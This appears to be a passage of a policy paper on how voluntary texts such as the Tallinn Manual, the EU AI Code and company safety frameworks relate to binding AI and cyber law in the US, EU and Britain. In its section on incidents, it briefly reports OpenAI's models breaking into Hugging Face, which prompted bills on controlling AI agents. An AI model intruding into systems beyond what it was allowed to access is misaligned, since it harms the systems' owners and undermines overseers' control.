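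Shaffer and Pollack expect hard and soft law to support each other when powerful states agree, and to conflict when powerful states disagree and the choice of rule would benefit some at the expense of others. In a later article (Shaffer and Pollack, 2011), they found such a conflict over humanitarian intervention, where states and others had used soft-law pronouncements to undermine long-standing rules on the use of force.

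The EU's Act and its Code are a clear example of support. Israel's argument against a binding duty of due diligence is closer to the other pattern. A UN expert group had written a voluntary norm encouraging states to stop attacks from their territory, and Israel used the norm to argue that the law does not require them to do so.

Shaffer and Pollack also warn that a non-binding text can lose some of its advantages once it has legal consequences, because the parties then bargain over it more strategically. The dispute over the EU Code fits this pattern, since Meta's complaint that the Code went beyond the Act would have mattered little if no regulator had planned to use the Code.

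### Six claims that could be wrong

The theory and history of these texts suggest six conditions under which a text might lead a government to do something it otherwise would not.

| Condition | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action | Governments use a text when they need a common reference to act together | They act together without one |
| Low cost | They accept a text that costs them little freedom of action | They refuse a text that costs almost nothing |
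| Trusted authors | They follow a text if they trust its authors or helped to draft it | They help to draft it, then reject it |
| Visible breaches | They rely on a text when they can detect a breach and name the culprit | They can do both and still don't mention the text |
| Legal effect | They act on a text once a law or contract gives it consequences | They use it without any, or ignore it despite them |
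| Recent incident | They adopt a ready-made answer after something goes wrong | They have an incident and an answer, and don't use it |

One counterexample can show that a condition is not always necessary or not always sufficient, but estimating how often each claim holds takes more than a few well-known cases.

#### Joint action and low cost

The EU's statement about the Microsoft Exchange hacking fits the claim about joint action, because 27 governments needed common wording and found it in the UN's voluntary norms. But the governments that jointly blamed Russia for NotPetya did not cite any rule from the Tallinn Manual. They had to agree on who was responsible, but could leave out the law. When governments do need common wording, they seem to choose the least demanding text available, which would make them less likely to use a detailed rule book.

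The burden each rule would place on Britain explains its position on the Manual fairly well. Britain accepts that a victim may sometimes respond to an attack without warning, which leaves its own cyber forces freer. It rejects Rule 4 and a binding duty of due diligence, which would restrict those forces or add to its obligations. The same rule can burden some states much more than others. A strict ban on intrusions, for example, does little to restrict a government that has hardly any hackers.

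The Paris call of November 2026 counts against this claim. It has no deadlines and nobody to check compliance, yet the United States did not sign. According to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump had already posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. A government may refuse a text because it dislikes the message, even if the terms would place no burden on it.

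#### Trusted authors and visible breaches

The European Commission appointed the people who wrote the Code, found the Code adequate, and then sent developers questions that closely followed its safety chapter, as the claim about trust predicts. In cyber operations, however, Britain took part in the consultations on the 2017 Manual but rejected Rule 4 fifteen months after the Manual was published. The consultations may simply have helped British lawyers identify their objections earlier.

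Distrust of AI companies can do more than trust to make governments act on voluntary safety frameworks, because legislators who trusted the companies completely would have less reason to turn their promises into law. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to US senators that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They welcomed recent voluntary commitments as a step forward, but wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

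A recent cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which forced the government to take some services offline in November 2026, shows why attribution matters. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not established who they were, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Until they do, Britain cannot accuse any state of breaking a Tallinn rule or a UN norm.

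Attribution makes a legal accusation possible, but a government also has to want to make one. In April 2025, France could name Russia as the culprit and had a legal position that covered the attacks, but it did not accuse Russia of violating French sovereignty.

The condition that a promise can be checked also conflicts with the condition that it is easy to keep. The Paris promise to support outside testing "where appropriate" is easy to keep because the signatories decide when testing is appropriate, which is also why nobody can check whether they have kept it.

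#### Legal effect and recent incidents

The Code is also the best evidence for the claim about legal effect, because the Commission can fine companies that break the underlying Act. But the Code has both official authors and legal consequences, so we cannot tell from this example which mattered more. By contrast, Colorado legislators removed the NIST-based defence from their state's law before anyone could use it.

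Legal effect is not necessary either. Germany cited the Tallinn Manual in its 2021 position although no law required it to. Whether a text needs legal effect may depend on what the government is doing. A legal adviser can use a persuasive book to write a position paper, but an official who wants to fine a company needs a statute. Contracts have influenced governments in a less welcome way. When Anthropic's limits on military use conflicted with what the Defense Department wanted, the department tried to remove them.

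WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists bills that members of Congress proposed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the attack when they announced their bill, which would have NIST develop ways to discover and control AI agents.

On 4 June, before the incident, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law that contained part of the answer. According to a summary from Trahan's office, it already defined a "frontier AI framework". The incident did not produce the idea, but it probably increased demand for it.

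Governments sometimes don't use a legal argument that is available to them. After the Sony hack, American officials had a serious incident and a named culprit, but they did not use Schmitt's argument about sovereignty.

### The argument that voluntary texts prepare law

Supporters of voluntary texts often argue that they are a first draft of legislation. The argument has four steps:

1. Legislators do not know in advance which duties AI developers can reasonably carry out.
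2. Developers who try a voluntary text find out, and outsiders can see the results.
3. Legislators keep what worked and repair what did not.
4. The resulting law is better than one written without this experience, or it passes where the other would have failed.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, relied on the first premise in 2023 when he said that Britain should not rush to regulate AI before it fully understood it, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. His argument was reasonable at the time, but it is less persuasive now that the EU and California have had rules in force long enough to learn from those too.

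The second premise is true only of promises that outsiders can check. METR, for example, could examine Anthropic's claim about its threshold only with private access. Companies that volunteer also try only the measures they are willing to accept. Legislators cannot learn from thresholds that companies set for themselves how well a threshold set by the state would work.

US proposals on access to new models offer some evidence for the third premise. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 let developers show the government their models before release. On 21 July Senator Mark Warner proposed a package that would make such access compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as the first federal mandate of its kind. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, records that two weeks later he and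 four other Democratic senators pressed the administration about its unpredictable oversight and opaque standards.

Warner then introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, also Democrats (PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). The bill, dated 24 September, would set up an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release. By early October the three senators had tried to force a vote on it, and Schatz had told Grube that companies should not be regulating themselves (*Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026).

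The senators found specific faults in a voluntary scheme and proposed a binding version, much as the argument predicts. But Warner's first proposal came seven weeks after the order, so he had little time to learn from it, and he may have wanted compulsory access anyway.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is closer to existing safety frameworks. It would require developers of the most capable models to write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure, transparency and outside audits, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission would enforce a separate disclosure bill from two Democrats and two Republicans, according to *Senators move to force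 AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026).

The bill based least on company practice seems the least likely to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass. The pattern resembles California's path from SB 1047 to SB 53 and offers some support for the fourth premise. But the bill would probably struggle anyway, because it would stop the industry's main project and some offenders could face 20 years in prison.

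### The argument that they delay it

Critics of voluntary texts start from the politics of passing a law instead of its content:

1. Legislators have little time, and the pressure on them is greatest just after an incident.
2. A voluntary text lets leaders claim that someone is already dealing with the problem.
3. Some legislators who would have supported a law then no longer do.
4. The public is worse protected than it would have been under that law.

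Congress in 2026 is good evidence for the first premise. In mid-September the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections. The Senate also left without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The second premise was already a complaint at the time of the Bletchley summit, when Clara Maguire of the British group The Citizens objected to giving large technology companies a forum to tell world leaders about their progress on voluntary commitments. "This is not how regulation works," she said in Context's *Britain's AI Summit*.

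The third premise is the hardest to establish. On 14 September, two weeks before the White House accord, Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)). The accord therefore did not deprive the Senate's bill of his signature. It could still have lost the bill votes, but it did not stop senators from making proposals. On 7 October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits. None of the bipartisan proposals had become law by late November, according to a summary of a post by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

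Whether the public loses by waiting for a law depends on the law. Warner and Schatz's bill would add penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). If Northlake broke one of the board's standards for 30 days to avoid a delay that would cost it $50 million, it could owe up to $7.5 million. Paying the penalty would still cost less than obeying, but the penalty would be larger than any fine for breaking the accord. Officials would also have seen the model before its release.

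The FRONTIER Act is a more complicated case because it would replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a national standard. If that standard were weaker than the state laws, a voluntary text that delayed it would leave the public better protected. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies feared that a weaker federal standard would replace stronger state laws, and asked Congress to let states go further than the federal minimum.

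### Britain's compact before a bill

In 2024 the Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". That July the new government was about to announce an AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, but took it out at the last minute without giving a reason (GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*). LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* complained in December 2025 that there was still no bill.

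On 30 November 2026 Burnham called for an international "Manchester Compact" instead. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. Britain wants the G20 to agree to this at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated British law in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

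Three prime ministers promoted voluntary arrangements and passed no AI safety statute, which is consistent with the delay argument. But three people who followed the decision in 2024 explained it in other ways, and none suggested that voluntary agreements had made a law seem unnecessary. A technology executive suspected that ministers did not want to undermine their message about economic growth, an analyst mentioned limits on how many bills each department could bring, and a LabourList contributor blamed competing priorities.

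Britain could require any company that sells models there to report serious incidents, as the EU already does. This part of the compact does not need to wait for the G20. There is a fair case for seeking an international agreement before regulating how models are developed, because most leading developers train their models abroad, and a British law would have trouble controlling how an American company develops its next model.

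The compact may also end up vague, because the G20 includes the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for guardrails. Shaffer and Pollack's theory suggests that a government that dislikes the EU's stricter AI Act could later cite a weak compact as the proper international standard.

Whether waiting is wise depends heavily on whether the later law passes. Suppose a British law passed now would cut the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 8% a year, while a better one passed in two years would cut it to 5%. Over five years, the expected number of incidents is 0.40 if the government acts now and 0.35 if it waits (two years at 10% and three at 5%). But if there is an even chance that the later law never passes, the expected number under waiting rises to about 0.43. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the later law is at least two-thirds likely to pass.

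Parliament could do even better by passing the weaker law now and replacing it in two years, which would result in an expected 0.31 incidents. The main objection is that the first law might use up the political support needed for the second. This is the delay argument applied to a weak law instead of a voluntary text.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for AI legislation in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Under his proposals, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

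Both arguments can explain why this came from Anthropic. In February, the company had dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. According to the preparation argument, the failure of that voluntary promise showed which duty would have to bind everyone. According to the delay argument, officials had been able to point for more than two years to a promise that the company then gave up under competitive pressure.

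David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate, often by burdening smaller rivals. This charge is hard to reconcile with Trump's objection to the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, which was that strong regulation would bankrupt these companies. A law could ruin some companies and enrich others, but someone who makes both objections needs to say which companies would benefit.

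The details of the plan support Sacks only in part. Resident evaluators might cost $5 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford but which might put a company with 50 employees out of business. That would give Anthropic an advantage unless the law exempted small developers. The waiting period would have nearly the opposite effect, because it would hold back the developer with the strongest model while others caught up.

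Capture is a more serious concern with Anthropic's draft bill, because the bill sets the threshold for halting a model above the harm from any incident disclosed by early November, including Anthropic's own. Sacks's charge would be much stronger if Congress adopted such a threshold after Anthropic had lobbied against a lower one, and weaker if the final law restricted Anthropic at least as much as its competitors.

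This is also a problem for the preparation argument. If companies choose which measures to try and then advise legislators on the results, they may prepare the way for a law they would have been comfortable with from the start.

### What would favour each argument

Several decisions over the next year or so could help to separate the two arguments.

| Decision | Would favour preparation | Would favour delay |
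|---|---|---|
| Britain's next step after the G20 summit | Ministers introduce a bill based on the compact | Ministers cite the compact as a reason not to have a bill |
| Congress's treatment of the FRONTIER Act | Members correct faults that voluntary schemes exposed | Former supporters drop it and cite the White House accord |
| The use of audits under the accord | Legislators use the findings to write minimum standards | Officials cite the audits as proof that no law is needed, without publishing the findings |

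If Trump vetoed the FRONTIER Act for the reasons he gave before the accord, the veto would not support either argument. A British bill in 2028 would not settle the matter either, unless it contained something ministers had learned from the negotiations. A duty to report incidents would not be enough, because they could have written one in 2024.

Comparing countries that have voluntary texts with countries that don't would be misleading. Governments that don't want a law have the most reason to promote a voluntary alternative, so countries with voluntary texts would tend to legislate later even if the texts had no effect. Following the same legislators over time would be more informative. If ten senators supported a duty of care in mid-September 2026 and opposed it in October, and their staff wrote in notes from those weeks that the accord was the reason, that would be strong evidence that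 the accord delayed legislation. If the staff mentioned only the expected veto, the accord would probably have made no difference to the senators' votes.
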